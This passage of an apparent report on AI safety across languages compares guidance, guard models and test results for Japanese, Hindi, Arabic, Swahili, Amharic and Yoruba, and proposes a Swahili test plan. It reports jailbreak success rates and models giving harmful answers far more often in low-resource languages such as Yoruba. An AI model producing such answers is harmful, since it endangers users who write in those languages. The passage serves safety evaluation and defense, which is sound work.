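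| Japanese | National guidelines, OWASP 2025 list, NIST framework | PolyGuard, HaloGuard | Jailbreaks succeeded 64% and 33% of the time against two models (English: 26% and 23%) |
| Hindi | OWASP 2025 list | Llama Guard 4, PolyGuard, HaloGuard | PolyGuard missed 40% of hateful sentences in Latin letters (English: 1%) |
| Arabic | NIST framework | PolyGuard, HaloGuard | PolyGuard missed 16% of hateful sentences (English: 1%) |
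| Swahili | None listed by OWASP or NIST | HaloGuard, *AfriGuard*'s small guard | Harmful answers: Claude Haiku 4.5 11%, Claude Opus 4.8 1% (English: 2% for both) |
| Amharic | None listed by OWASP or NIST | HaloGuard, *AfriGuard*'s small guard | Haiku 8%, Opus 0% (English: 2% for both) |
| Yoruba | None listed by OWASP or NIST | HaloGuard, *AfriGuard*'s small guard | Haiku 58%, Opus 7% (English: 2% for both) |

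The Hindi and Arabic figures come from Sabadin and colleagues, who used the guards outside their intended task. The Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba figures come from the faithfully translated requests in *TukaBench*. There are 100 of these requests per language, so differences of a few points among these figures mean little.

### Does missing guidance explain weak defenses?

The table gives little support for a simple link between guidance and defenses. As noted earlier, Japanese has plenty of guidance but weak safeguards against jailbreaks. Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba all lack OWASP and NIST translations, but Haiku's harmful rate ranges from 8% to 58% across them. The lack of translations can't explain that range, or why two models from one company differ by 51 points in Yoruba.

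Scarce data explains more of the gap between languages. Akinode and colleagues found that among African languages written in Latin letters, models generally did best in Swahili and Hausa, which have the most data, and worst in Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba. Amharic has about as much data as Hausa, but models gave many more off-target answers in it, probably because they split its script into so many pieces. Azime and colleagues found a similar pattern in general ability. Across 14 African languages, the amount of web text had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's accuracy at sorting texts by topic.

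Shortages of money and trained people probably hold back both guidance and safety data, but safety data requires much more of both. *AfriGuard* needed 30 annotators and ten language coordinators, with support from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org, while three volunteers translated OWASP's list into Korean. A donor could fix the shortage of Swahili guidance within months and barely reduce the shortage of Swahili safety data.

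The people who train the models also don't read local guidance. Anthropic's staff decided how to train Haiku, and a Yoruba edition of OWASP's list would not have changed their decisions. Advice for developers would have to be in a language they already read, and at most of the companies in these tests they read English.

Even local practitioners may not need a translation. *AfriGuard* places nine of its ten languages mainly in English-speaking settings and the tenth, Wolof, in a French-speaking one. An engineer in Lagos or Dar es Salaam can probably read OWASP's English text. But that text includes no advice to repeat safety tests in Yoruba or Swahili, and this omission matters more than the lack of a translation. Translation may matter more for nurses and clinic managers, who can recognize a dangerous answer but may be less used to technical English.

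As with the Japanese results, the tests in the table left out the precautions that deployers add, and those are what guidance could improve. The evidence therefore suggests that missing guidance is not a main cause of weak refusals in the models themselves, but it doesn't show whether missing guidance makes finished products less safe.

An experiment with 60 teams building Swahili assistants on the same model could settle that. Twenty teams would receive a guide in Swahili that includes advice on language testing, twenty would receive the same guide in English, and twenty would receive no guide. Researchers would then send the same harmful and harmless requests to all 60 finished assistants. Comparing the two groups that received guides would show the effect of translation, and comparing the English-guide group with the no-guide group would show the effect of the advice itself.

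### What guidance could still change

Model choice is probably the most valuable decision a guide could influence. On requests written by Nigerians and adapted to each language's setting, Haiku gave harmful answers to 28% in Swahili, compared with 12% for Opus. The gap was much smaller in English, at 23% for Haiku and 20% for Opus. A team that compared the two models only in English might reasonably buy Haiku because it is cheaper, without learning that it gave harmful answers more than twice as often as Opus in Swahili.

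The same goes for guards. In *AfriGuard*, nearly half the specialized guards scored an F1 of about 53 or less at telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages, while general commercial models mostly did much better. For agents, Demirkiran and Ernstberger also found that small guards changed their verdicts in Swahili and Amharic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did not.

*AfriGuard* trained a guard with only 270 million parameters on African data, and the guard was competitive with models up to 30 times its size. The test favored it because Grok 3 wrote both its training examples and the test requests. But a health service could run a guard this small on its own modest hardware, which would keep patients' messages on site.

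Guidance should also warn teams that some model judges fail to grade harmful material. *AfriGuard* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested as a judge, returned no verdict on 5% of unsafe requests in English and 36% in African languages. Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict on 63% and 71%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.1% of both, and people agreed with at least 94% of its labels in Swahili. A team that ignores the missing verdicts may grade mostly the milder cases and so overestimate how safe its assistant is.

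The Tanzanian team could start from two existing test sets. *AfriGuard* includes 982 Swahili test requests, half of them meant to be harmless, and *UbuntuGuard* has 435 Swahili conversations. Both draw on Kenyan settings, so the team's nurses would need to replace some of the institutions and add questions about medicines sold in Tanzania. They should sort the assistant's answers into harmful, refused, helpful and off-target. The off-target category is needed because most tests would count an answer to some other question as harmless, even though it leaves the parent with the open bottle not knowing what to do.
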